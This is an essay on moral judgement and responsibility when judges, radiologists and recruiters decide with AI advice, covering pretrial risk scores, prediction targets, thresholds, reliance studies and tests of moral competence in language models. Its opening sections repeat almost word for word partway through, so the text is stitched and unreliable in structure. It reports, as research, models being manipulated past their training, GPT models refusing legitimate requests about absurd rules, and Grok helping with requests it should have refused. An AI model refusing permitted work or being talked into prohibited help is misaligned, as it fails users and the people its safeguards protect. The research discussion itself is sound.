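# Moral Judgement and Responsibility in High-Stakes Decisions Made with AI Advice

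## Moral decisions made with AI advice

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges get such advice about defendants awaiting trial, radiologists about brain scans, and recruiters about job applications. The decision is often partly moral. *Smart but Not Moral* (Ernst, Gutmann et al., 2026) points out that high-stakes decisions of this kind often lack a clear ground truth, meaning an independently checkable correct answer that could be used to score the advice.

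A judge may have to decide whether a man arrested for burglary waits for trial at home or in jail. The file contains the police report, his criminal record and a risk score of 7 out of 10, with a recommendation to detain him. The score is on the scale used by COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and sentencing, where 10 is the highest risk of reoffending or not appearing in court. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) based its experiments on real COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The researchers chose their own cutoff, labelling scores up to 5 "grant bail" and higher scores "deny bail".

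Bail is supposed to protect the community and bring defendants back to court, but it can seriously harm defendants who cannot pay it. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, whose judge set bail at $7,500 after he was arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

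Such advice is now routine. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment tool that scientists built with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. By December 2025, it was in place in 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) recommend that the state's courts keep using it to support decisions but not let it replace case-by-case judgment.

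### From court records to a score

Before the software can show the judge a score of 7, its developer has to choose an outcome for it to predict. The judge wants to know whether this man will run away or hurt somebody, but court records contain missed hearings and arrests instead.

The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), from the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, defines "failure to appear" as a missed hearing that led the court to issue a warrant or respond similarly, and "new criminal activity" as an arrest while on release. A defendant who overslept therefore counts the same as one who left the state if the court issues a warrant for both. The arrest of an innocent person counts as new criminal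 activity, but a burglary that nobody reports does not. Choosing arrests as the outcome is therefore a decision about fairness as well as data, because arrests depend partly on the habits of the local police.

Developers also weigh practical concerns when they choose what a model should predict. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. They wanted a target that was valid, simple and possible for a model to predict well, and they sometimes replaced a target that proved too hard to predict. None of them worked in courts, but developers there probably feel similar pressures.

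Accurate predictions can make it hard to notice that an algorithm's target was poorly chosen. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score because spending did not track need equally in the two groups.

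They also describe a subtler problem, which they call decision dependency, in which earlier decisions have shaped the outcomes in the file. In child welfare, a family that received an investigation and services may have done well because of the help, and a naive model will mark similar families as low-risk. Suppose X is what the file records about a person, Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome if the agency does not intervene. The agency needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention, but a model trained on the whole file estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given what past officials did. One fix is to train only on people who received no intervention. For bail, that means released defendants, and it works only if the recorded facts account for how judges chose whom to release.

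Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write prediction code for such settings. In the child-welfare task, when the prompt gave no hint about the problem, none of the six earlier models produced the repair, and the five newer ones produced it in 23% of responses. With full instructions, the rate rose to 99–100%. An analyst who leaves this step to a language model may therefore end up with a prediction target that no person chose.

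### From a score to a recommendation

Nothing in a 7 tells the judge to detain anyone. Somebody has to say how much risk is too much.

In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 felony cases from two districts. Among released defendants in the lowest risk category for new criminal activity, 92% had no new arrest or charge before their case closed, compared with about 60% in the highest category. If a rule jailed everyone in the highest category, roughly six of every ten people it jailed would have had no new arrest or charge if released. More data would not settle whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on how one weighs the harm of a burglary to its victim against months of another person's liberty.

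Courts that use the PSA make this choice locally. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores are computed the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction converts them into a recommendation according to its own framework, circumstances and values. New Orleans, for example, uses a matrix in which the violence flag moves a defendant up one risk level. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others to choose a release level for each box of a grid. Detention is not in the grid, because the law determines who is eligible for it. The guide also warns that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many places add instructions about the charge. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in neighbouring counties, even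 if both counties read the data correctly.

There is a further gap, and I think it is the less obvious one.

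## Moral decisions made with AI advice

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges get such advice about defendants awaiting trial, radiologists about brain scans, and recruiters about job applications. The decision is often partly moral. *Smart but Not Moral* (Ernst, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such high-stakes decisions often lack a clear ground truth, meaning an independently checkable correct answer that could be used to score the advice.

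A judge, for example, may have to decide whether a defendant arrested for burglary waits for trial at home or in jail. The file contains the police report, the defendant's criminal record, a risk score of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and a recommendation to detain him. The scale comes from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, based experiments on real COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where 10 is the highest risk of reoffending or not appearing in court. The researchers chose the cutoff themselves, labelling scores up to 5 "grant bail" and higher scores "deny bail".

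Bail is meant to protect the community and bring defendants back to court, but it can do them serious harm. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who was arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can lead to someone losing a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

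Such advice is now routine. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk instrument that scientists built with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. By December 2025, New Mexico had it in 12 of its 13 judicial districts. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) recommends that the state's courts keep the PSA as decision support and not let it replace case-by-case judgment.

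### From court records to a score

Before the judge can see a score of 7, the developer has to pick an outcome for the software to predict. The judge wants to know whether this man will run away or hurt somebody, but court records contain missed hearings and arrests instead.

The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. APPR, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, defines the two scored outcomes in its *PSA Research Summary* (2021). "Failure to appear" means that a person missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or took similar action. A defendant who overslept therefore counts the same as one who left the state if the court issues a warrant for each. "New criminal activity" means an arrest while on release, so it includes the arrest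 of an innocent person but not a burglary that nobody reports. Using arrests as the outcome also lets local police habits affect the score, which makes this seemingly technical choice a choice about fairness.

Developers consider more than validity when they choose what a model should predict. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. They wanted a valid target, but also a simple one that a model could predict well, and they sometimes replaced a target that proved too hard to predict. None of them worked in courts, but developers there probably feel similar pressure.

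Accurate predictions can hide a poor choice of target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Its cost predictions looked well calibrated by race, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score because spending did not track need equally in the two groups.

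They also describe a subtler problem, decision dependency, in which earlier decisions have already shaped the outcomes in the file. In child welfare, a family that was investigated and given services may have done well because of the help, and a naive model will mark similar families as low-risk. The agency needs E[Y(0) | X], where X is what the file records about a person and Y(0) is the outcome if the agency does not intervene. A model trained on the whole file instead estimates E[Y | X], where Y is the recorded outcome under whatever past officials did. One repair is to train only on people who received no intervention. For bail, that means released defendants, and it works only if the recorded facts account for how judges chose whom to release.

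Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write prediction code for such settings. Without a hint about the problem, none of the six earlier models adequately fixed it in the child-welfare task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of responses. Full instructions raised the rate to 99–100%. An analyst who leaves this step to a language model may therefore end up with a target that no person chose.

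### From a score to a recommendation

Nothing in a 7 tells the judge to detain anyone. Somebody has to say how much risk is too much.

Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 felony cases from two districts in New Mexico. Among released defendants, 92% of those in the lowest risk category for new criminal activity had no new arrest or charge before their case closed, compared with about 60% in the highest category. If those defendants are typical, a rule that jails everyone in the highest category would jail about six people who would not have been arrested or charged again for every four who would. More data would not settle whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on how one weighs the harm of a crime such as burglary against months of a defendant's liberty.

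Courts that use the PSA make this choice locally. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the scores are the same for all jurisdictions, but each jurisdiction has its own circumstances, values and framework for converting scores into a recommendation. New Orleans, for instance, uses a matrix in which the violence flag moves a defendant up one risk level. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others to choose a release level for each box of a grid. The grid does not include detention, because the law determines who is eligible for it. The guide also warns that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, which is why many places add instructions about the charge. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in neighbouring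 counties, even if both counties read the data correctly.

Imai and colleagues stress that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene. It does not estimate what an intervention would change. This matters for cash bail, which requires defendants to deposit money to go free. According to APPR's guide, methodologically adequate studies do not show that such up-front payments improve either court appearance or public safety. If that is right, cash bail set in response to a high risk score may achieve neither, even when the score is accurate.

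### From a recommendation to the decision

The judge can follow the recommendation or depart from it because of what the lawyers said, how serious the charge is, or whether the man has a job and a home. Reliance is the extent to which the final choice follows the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. A judge who distrusts the score may still follow it.

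Agreement with the advice is a poor measure of its influence, since the judge and the software would often have agreed anyway. A randomised trial can measure that influence by comparing decisions made with and without the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the PSA in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision differed from the PSA recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the PSA and 24.5% with it. The advice therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, a small increase from 69.9%. When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the recommendation tended to be harsher. In Utah, Imai and colleagues found that the judges tended to be harsher, imposing cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it.

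A policy change in Kentucky helps separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges there already knew whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation of no money bail for the low and moderate groups. The way risk was predicted did not change, but McKay reports that lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, with no change just above it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the research behind McKay's article, Albright puts the increase at 30–40% for marginal cases. Albright infers from the pattern of decisions that judges who release someone on the legislature's recommendation can expect to share the blame if it goes wrong. This is consistent with how judges behave before elections, when they have more reason to fear blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang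 (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal soon after, with little change in pretrial misconduct.

All this concerns decision support, not full automation, in which a rule determines the outcome and no person has a final say over the individual case. In hiring, one can become the other, because a rejection that no human reviews is an automated decision, whatever the employer calls the software. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey of hiring managers in which 35% used AI to screen or rank applications, and 32% said that AI recommends or ranks candidates while humans make every final decision. But in a survey reported by HR Dive, only 26% required human oversight of every rejection.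 These figures come from the trade press and deserve some caution.

### What anyone can check afterwards

If a radiologist misses a small bleed on a brain scan, a colleague can look at the scan again. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested software on 2,960 scans against a consensus of the original report and a further reading by a radiologist with seven years' experience. Similar scoring is possible in daily use. For one of three AI services that had run in routine practice for over 15 months, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) lists 565 detected cases, 15 missed cases and 153 false alarms. It also shows bleeds that the software had marked but radiologists had left out of their reports. Expert readers can be wrong too, but whether a scan shows a bleed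 is a matter of fact.

Part of the bail decision can be checked in the same way, by comparing scores with later arrests among people whom judges released. Severson and colleagues cite an earlier validation in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which found that the PSA had an AUC of 0.64 for both missed hearings and new criminal activity. This means, roughly, that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

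For people who stayed in jail, there is no outcome to compare, because no one can observe what they would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, in which the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. McKay notes that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant disappears or commits a crime, which may push judges towards harshness.

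Imai and colleagues make the missing information explicit by using their own labels to sort defendants according to what would happen under each of two decisions.

| Type of defendant | If released | If the judge imposes cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | no rearrest | no rearrest |
| Preventable | rearrest | no rearrest |
| Backlash | no rearrest | rearrest |
| Hopeless | rearrest | rearrest |

If the judge imposes bail and no arrest follows, the defendant may be "preventable", meaning that bail prevented an arrest, or "safe", meaning that there would have been no arrest without bail either. The record looks the same in both cases.

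Statisticians can partly get around this with randomised trials or by comparing lenient and strict judges, but their results so far do not agree. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA did not make decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the PSA alone would have been worse, with more needless cash bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The studies used different methods, so their results may both be correct. Both count a decision as accurate if it matches what the defendant did or would have done.

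That yardstick does not measure whether detention was right. Even if the judge knew that this man, if released, would steal a bicycle in the third week, two people who accepted every fact could still disagree about whether preventing the theft justified 83 days in jail. Scoring the software against what judges usually decide would not help either, since that measures only functional alignment, meaning its agreement with human outputs, and the judges may have been wrong.

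### The parties and what they have to judge

Several parties are involved in the burglary case. The developer chose which outcome to predict and built the score. The deploying organisation, here the court system, adopted the tool and set the rule that turns a score of 7 into "detain". The judge, as decision-maker, receives the advice and has the final say. The affected people are the defendant, anyone he might rob, and the family that depends on his wages. An onlooker, such as a juror or a newspaper reader, judges the judge. Ernst and colleagues argue that one system cannot fit the moral values of all these parties at once, and that the decision-maker's values may weigh most in practice, because the decision-maker can adopt or override the recommendation.

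A decision is high-stakes when getting it wrong can do serious and lasting damage to someone's liberty, health or livelihood. Three moral judgments recur in such decisions. Fairness concerns whether the decision treats a person as it would treat others whose cases are alike in the respects that matter. Harm concerns who ends up worse off under each option, how badly, and whether anything justifies it. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the decision and its results, which can mean owing reasons, deserving blame or owing compensation.

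## What matching human behaviour does and does not show

Suppose a court replaces its risk score with a language model, software trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. The model is given the burglary defendant's file and writes a recommendation to detain him, with a paragraph of reasons. The vendor reports that the model agreed with experienced judges in 97% of past cases. Whether this should reassure the judge depends on what counted as agreement and what produced it.

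### Agreement, perceived fit and competence

Functional alignment, also called behavioural alignment, can mean agreement with people or with a set standard. The vendor's 97% figure measures agreement with past judges' rulings, including the bad ones. If the county's judges had routinely jailed people who could not pay $500, a model that learned from their rulings would also recommend jailing them, and would agree with the judges nearly every time.

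Moral alignment is the fit a person perceives between the values in a system's decision logic and their own moral intuitions. For example, a judge may believe that people who have always come to court deserve release. When she learns that the system gives past attendance a lot of weight, she feels that it decides as she would. The defendant, who missed two hearings while he was sleeping in his car, finds the same system callous, so it is morally aligned for her but not for him.

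Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, whatever the reason. Suppose a young man ought to be released before his trial. An AI model recommends release, but only because his file contains a letter from a law firm whose clients judges usually released in the past, so the recommendation is right by luck.

A system is morally competent if it produces morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. A competent system would recommend release because the young man has a home, attends his hearings and has threatened nobody. It would change its recommendation if he had threatened a witness, but not if he had hired a different lawyer.

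The distinction between performance and competence comes from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. The same overview describes a stronger sense of moral competence, which belongs only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models do not have this stronger competence. The roadmap's definition is more modest and concerns only what a model's outputs depend on.

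### Moral alignment depends on who perceives it

Ernst and colleagues treat moral alignment as a relation between a system and a particular stakeholder, so it can differ between a judge and a defendant, or even between two judges in the same courthouse. They describe such differences using Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. According to this theory, moral judgement rests on a small set of evolved psychological systems, which people and cultures weight differently. The original theory had five systems, and later work made it six by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality.

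| Foundation | What it concerns | How it might come up in a bail case |
|---|---|---|
| Care | suffering and the protection of vulnerable people | The defendant's children depend on his wages |
| Equality | equal treatment or equal outcomes | Two people face the same charge, but only one can afford bail |
| Proportionality | reward according to merit | A defendant who attended every earlier hearing has earned some trust |
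| Loyalty | obligations to one's own group | The victim is local and the defendant is not |
| Authority | respect for hierarchy and social order | The defendant ignored an earlier court order |
| Purity | contamination and the sacred | The burglar broke into a church |

A judge who cares most about proportionality may be comfortable with a tool that counts every past conviction, while one who cares most about equality may object that some neighbourhoods have more police and therefore more convictions. No adjustment to the tool is likely to satisfy both, and some statistical measures of fairness are incompatible anyway.

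Psychologists still dispute the theory. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, use its categories to generate varied test cases but take no position on whether it correctly describes human psychology. Ernst and colleagues depend on it more, because they need it to identify which values a person and a system share.

A short research proposal predicts that moral alignment will affect how much people rely on AI advice. People tend to trust those who seem to share their values, so a judge may reject an accurate recommendation from a tool whose values seem wrong to her, or follow a flawed one from a tool whose values seem right. This is plausible, but the proposal contains no data, and its predictions still need to be tested in an experiment.

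Even if the predictions hold, people may perceive a good fit with a system whose values are wrong. Ernst and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred AI systems that matched their own predispositions. A recruiter who thinks that women make poor engineers would perceive a good fit with software that ranks women last. People can also misunderstand how a system reaches its decisions. The judge with the language model reads a well-written paragraph of reasons, and she may feel that the model shares her values whether or not those reasons played any part in the recommendation.

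### Why agreement on past cases is weak evidence about unusual ones

There is a simple argument against relying on the vendor's 97%. Its premises are listed separately below because people can reject the argument at different points.

1. A test shows that the system agreed with the standard on the cases in the test.
2. On those cases, several different considerations would have led to the same verdicts.
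3. Real use brings cases in which those considerations lead to different verdicts.
4. So agreement on the test is weak evidence about how the system will handle those cases.

Two models can match judges' decisions about equally often while using different criteria, so a court can't tell from those test results which criterion a model uses. Suppose one model recommends release for people who reliably attend court, and another recommends release for people who have a steady job. In the county's old files, nearly everyone with a steady job also attended court, and nearly everyone without one missed hearings, so the two models agree with the judges about equally often. Then a factory closes, and a woman who has never missed a hearing comes before the judge without a job. The first model recommends release, but the second recommends jail.

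Suppose that 1% of the cases the court will see are conflict cases like hers. If the court tests the model on 200 randomly chosen cases, the chance that none of them is a conflict case is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of exactly one is about 27%. So in roughly four tests out of ten, the court would see at most one conflict case, and it would probably dismiss a single disagreement as noise.

Suppose the model gets every conflict case wrong and everything else right. It will still be right 99% of the time. In a court with 10,000 cases a year, that leaves 100 wrong recommendations, all of them about people like the woman from the factory.

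A bigger random sample is of limited help. With 299 cases, the chance of including at least one conflict case reaches 95%, but a model that is wrong on every conflict case would still score about 99% on average. More cases make the estimate of that average more precise, but the high average still hides the errors. A test made up entirely of conflict cases would expose them, since this model would score zero. However, somebody has to suspect that employment and attendance might conflict before they can write that test.

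The model may still get the woman's case right, but its record on other cases gives little reason to expect that it will. The 1% figure is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If only one case in ten million were a conflict case, a court could reasonably ignore such cases.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) gave language models the same moral dilemma about a person of the same demographic group, varying only whether the text stated the person's identity as an explicit label or left the model to infer it. Without the label, harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the ranking of the models by safety changed. The shift persisted when the models inferred the identity correctly, so misidentification does not explain it. Models may be more careful when they see an explicit label than when the cue is less obvious. Much of what a file reveals about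 a person's background is implicit, so a vendor who tested only with labels would report fairness that defendants might not get.

Risk scores like the PSA are easier to check in this respect than language models, because anyone can list the nine facts the PSA uses, and there is no such list for a language model. People can use the list to spot some conflict cases in advance, such as the first-time defendants on serious charges in APPR's guide.

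### The facsimile problem and two others

A language model will give reasons for its advice if the user asks, but it can write good reasons for almost any recommendation. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that nothing in the architecture of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral output resembles the reasoning the output appears to reflect. Researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important facts.

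Ordinary exam questions are a poor remedy. In an interview with Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) explains that models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral test questions that experts wrote for humans and the commentary on the answers. The roadmap therefore calls for new, adversarial questions that are not already in a model's training data and that it cannot easily answer by guessing what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

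Models can also be brittle, meaning that small changes in a question produce very different answers. The roadmap describes a case in which models gave substantially different, and even opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response. If a court relied on such a model's advice, a clerk who redesigned the intake form could unknowingly change who goes to jail.

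Haas and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call moral multidimensionality. Many considerations bear on a moral decision, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people accept it if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week on which the lie is told makes no difference. A good test would therefore take one scenario and vary many details, some relevant and some irrelevant, to see which ones change the answer.

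The roadmap also identifies moral pluralism as a difficulty. Moral norms vary between cultures and professions, and people disagree about which answer is the right one to match, for example on who should receive a kidney. May and his co-authors do not think a clever test can remove this difficulty, and they suggest that a global effort to write culturally specific evaluations may be necessary. A single language model can also answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, so it may have no stable position for a test to find.

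### What the tests have measured

Few evaluations so far could distinguish competence from performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. About half asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the justification had produced the verdict. Without knowing that, one can't rule out that a model is only imitating moral competence.

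The survey also found that nearly every paper used prepackaged cases, in which the researchers had already picked out the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. In the burglary case, somebody would have reduced a thick file to four sentences about the charge, the record, the job and the family. A model that reads the whole file has to separate those facts from irrelevant details, such as parking tickets. Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging.

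*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on what happens when the important facts are harder to spot, using six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, the models and some ordinary people read 12 published moral vignettes. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and it added answers from professional philosophers.

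The researchers analysed the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a coefficient β for how often raters preferred it. Ordinary people's answers are set at β = 0, so the estimated chance that a system wins a comparison against them is e^β / (1 + e^β). On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had β = 0.33 for identifying relevant features on these vignettes, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. On the new vignettes, three of the six models were significantly worse than people at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, from β = 0.14 to β = −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%.

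Kilov, Hendy and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The drop is real, but 41% is hardly a collapse, and the other three models did not differ significantly from people. The design also changed two things at once, because the new vignettes were both noisier and unfamiliar. Models may have done well on the published ones partly because they had seen them in training. The ratings may also partly reflect whether raters liked the way a model writes. Philosophers did no better than ordinary people, which suggests either that moral philosophy does not help with such cases or that the raters could not see that it did.

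Noise seems to affect newer models less. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested eight of them on MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short cases. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. They compared the two answers using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar their meanings are. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

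This test can show that a model's answers are stable, but not that they are good. For evidence that they are good, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which models did well on clean cases. A competent model must also change its answer when a relevant fact changes, and a model that fails to do so could still pass this test.

The emotional stories came from an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues, who found that such distractors could shift language models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues contrast their result with that one, but Shaw's team measured judgements, while MORPH-1K measures lists of features. The models may also have differed, so perhaps the newer ones are more robust. It is equally possible that both results hold for the same model. That model would list the same considerations every time but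 still reach a different verdict when given a sad story, so the considerations it lists would not be what decides the verdict.

### Dispositions and written principles

Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that developers do not train the right considerations into a model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. In one common method, human raters compare several answers to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the main model towards answers with high predicted ratings. According to Millière, this training instils shallow behavioural dispositions, not a capacity for normative deliberation.

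The difference shows up when norms conflict, for instance when a helpful answer would also be harmful. People can override their first reaction and think about which norm matters more in the situation. Millière contends that language models lack a robust capacity to do this, which is why users can still manipulate them into giving answers their training was meant to prevent. He adds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have not solved the problem.

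Millière's evidence comes from people who deliberately try to trick a model, which people who prepare bail files don't normally do. But norms also conflict in honest cases. In nearly every bail file, the defendant's liberty conflicts with other people's safety. If raters mostly compared answers to easy prompts, their preferences give a model little guidance on hard ones, and a vendor who counts how often the model agrees with people will see little difference between the two. It is less clear whether Millière's diagnosis fits the newest models, because he wrote before most of them existed.

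Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how Claude should behave, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes Anthropic's approach as more grounded in open-ended moral reasoning and OpenAI's as more like applying a legal code. His lab tested how models respond when users want help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, and included control requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok distinguished between them just as poorly, but it helped with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds apart.

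Lazar thinks the Model Spec probably explains the GPT models' behaviour, though the companies' models also differ in many other ways. The experiment still illustrates the gap between producing required outputs and exercising moral judgement. A model that refuses every request to get round a rule will meet a standard that demands refusal, but it will also refuse when the rule is absurd.

Written principles that leave room for judgement still limit it. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, finds that Claude's prescribed discretion can include open-minded disagreement and refusing harmful requests, while other disagreement counts as misalignment or deceptive persistence. Anthropic also makes many moral choices beforehand, when it selects principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. A developer that scores its model against its own document measures functional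 alignment with that document. Instructing a model to use good judgement does not show that the model has it.

### The case for judging by behaviour

People who think behavioural evidence is enough have a strong reply, which is that nobody can look inside a judge's head either. Voters and governments choose judges on their records without first establishing why they decided as they did. A judge who gives good reasons in court may have based her decision on the defendant's accent. If conduct is enough for assessing judges, it seems unfair to demand more of software.

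This is partly right, but what a record tells us depends on what we already know about whoever produced it. Human judges learned about harm and fairness in broadly similar ways, so when one of them handles ordinary cases well, we have some reason to expect sensible behaviour in an unusual one. That inference can fail for judges, but it is much weaker for a model whose training data may have included the test answers. We also do not rely on judges' records alone. Lawyers argue with judges, appeal courts overturn their rulings, and colleagues gossip about them. Lazar similarly says that accountability institutions and informal enforcement support the coherence of human agents.

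Snoswell and colleagues propose a standard closer to how people judge each other. Reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, so a test should not require a single correct verdict. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, is consistent across morally similar cases and makes reasonable mistakes. Most of this can be observed in behaviour, but assessing it takes more than counting how often the agent's verdicts match people's.

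A better version of the behavioural view is that the fault lies with bad tests, not with behavioural evidence itself. A researcher who suspects that a model responds to jobs instead of attendance can write files in which the two don't go together. Shafiei and colleagues did something like this with demographic cues and found a gap that ordinary tests would have missed. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* applies the idea to reasons. It tests a model's argument with the critical questions that an argument of that type should survive, on the theory that an imitation will fail when someone challenges its individual steps. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure competence by structural conditions, without first deciding which human answers are correct.

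This reply refutes the view that behaviour can never be evidence of competence, but Haas and colleagues do not hold that view, since their own roadmap consists of behavioural tests. The reply also does not show that the vendor's 97% is evidence of competence, because that figure came from ordinary past cases. A test can only separate considerations its designers thought of, and a very large number of things might influence a model that reads free text.

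The best recent evidence for the behavioural view is that models have improved and that some earlier tests underestimated them. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents its benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas as a way to tell coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance. Professional philosophers wrote the rubrics, which list the points a good analysis should cover. Strong models covered only about 60–75% of the rubrics. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that nobody knows whether this is bad, because no humans took the same test. So they asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. The rubrics from three leading models captured 83.6–89.0% of what the human rubrics contained.

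Zhu and Lazar also checked the human rubrics against MoReBench's own instructions, which require each point to be something that most good answers would include. They judged that 44% of the points were too specific. After two language models reworded these points, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. If the rewording was fair, much of the apparent weakness in moral reasoning came from overly specific rubric points.

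Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86.2% of the human rubrics, a higher share than one of the three leading models did, but scored only 53.5 when it had to write an analysis of the dilemma. Either almost any language model can easily list moral considerations, or the rubric measure does not separate good models from mediocre ones. In both cases, a high score on that measure is weak evidence of what happens when a model has to decide. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results do not settle whether models reach judgements for the right sort of reasons, and that a model could do well on rubrics and still fail in messier settings.

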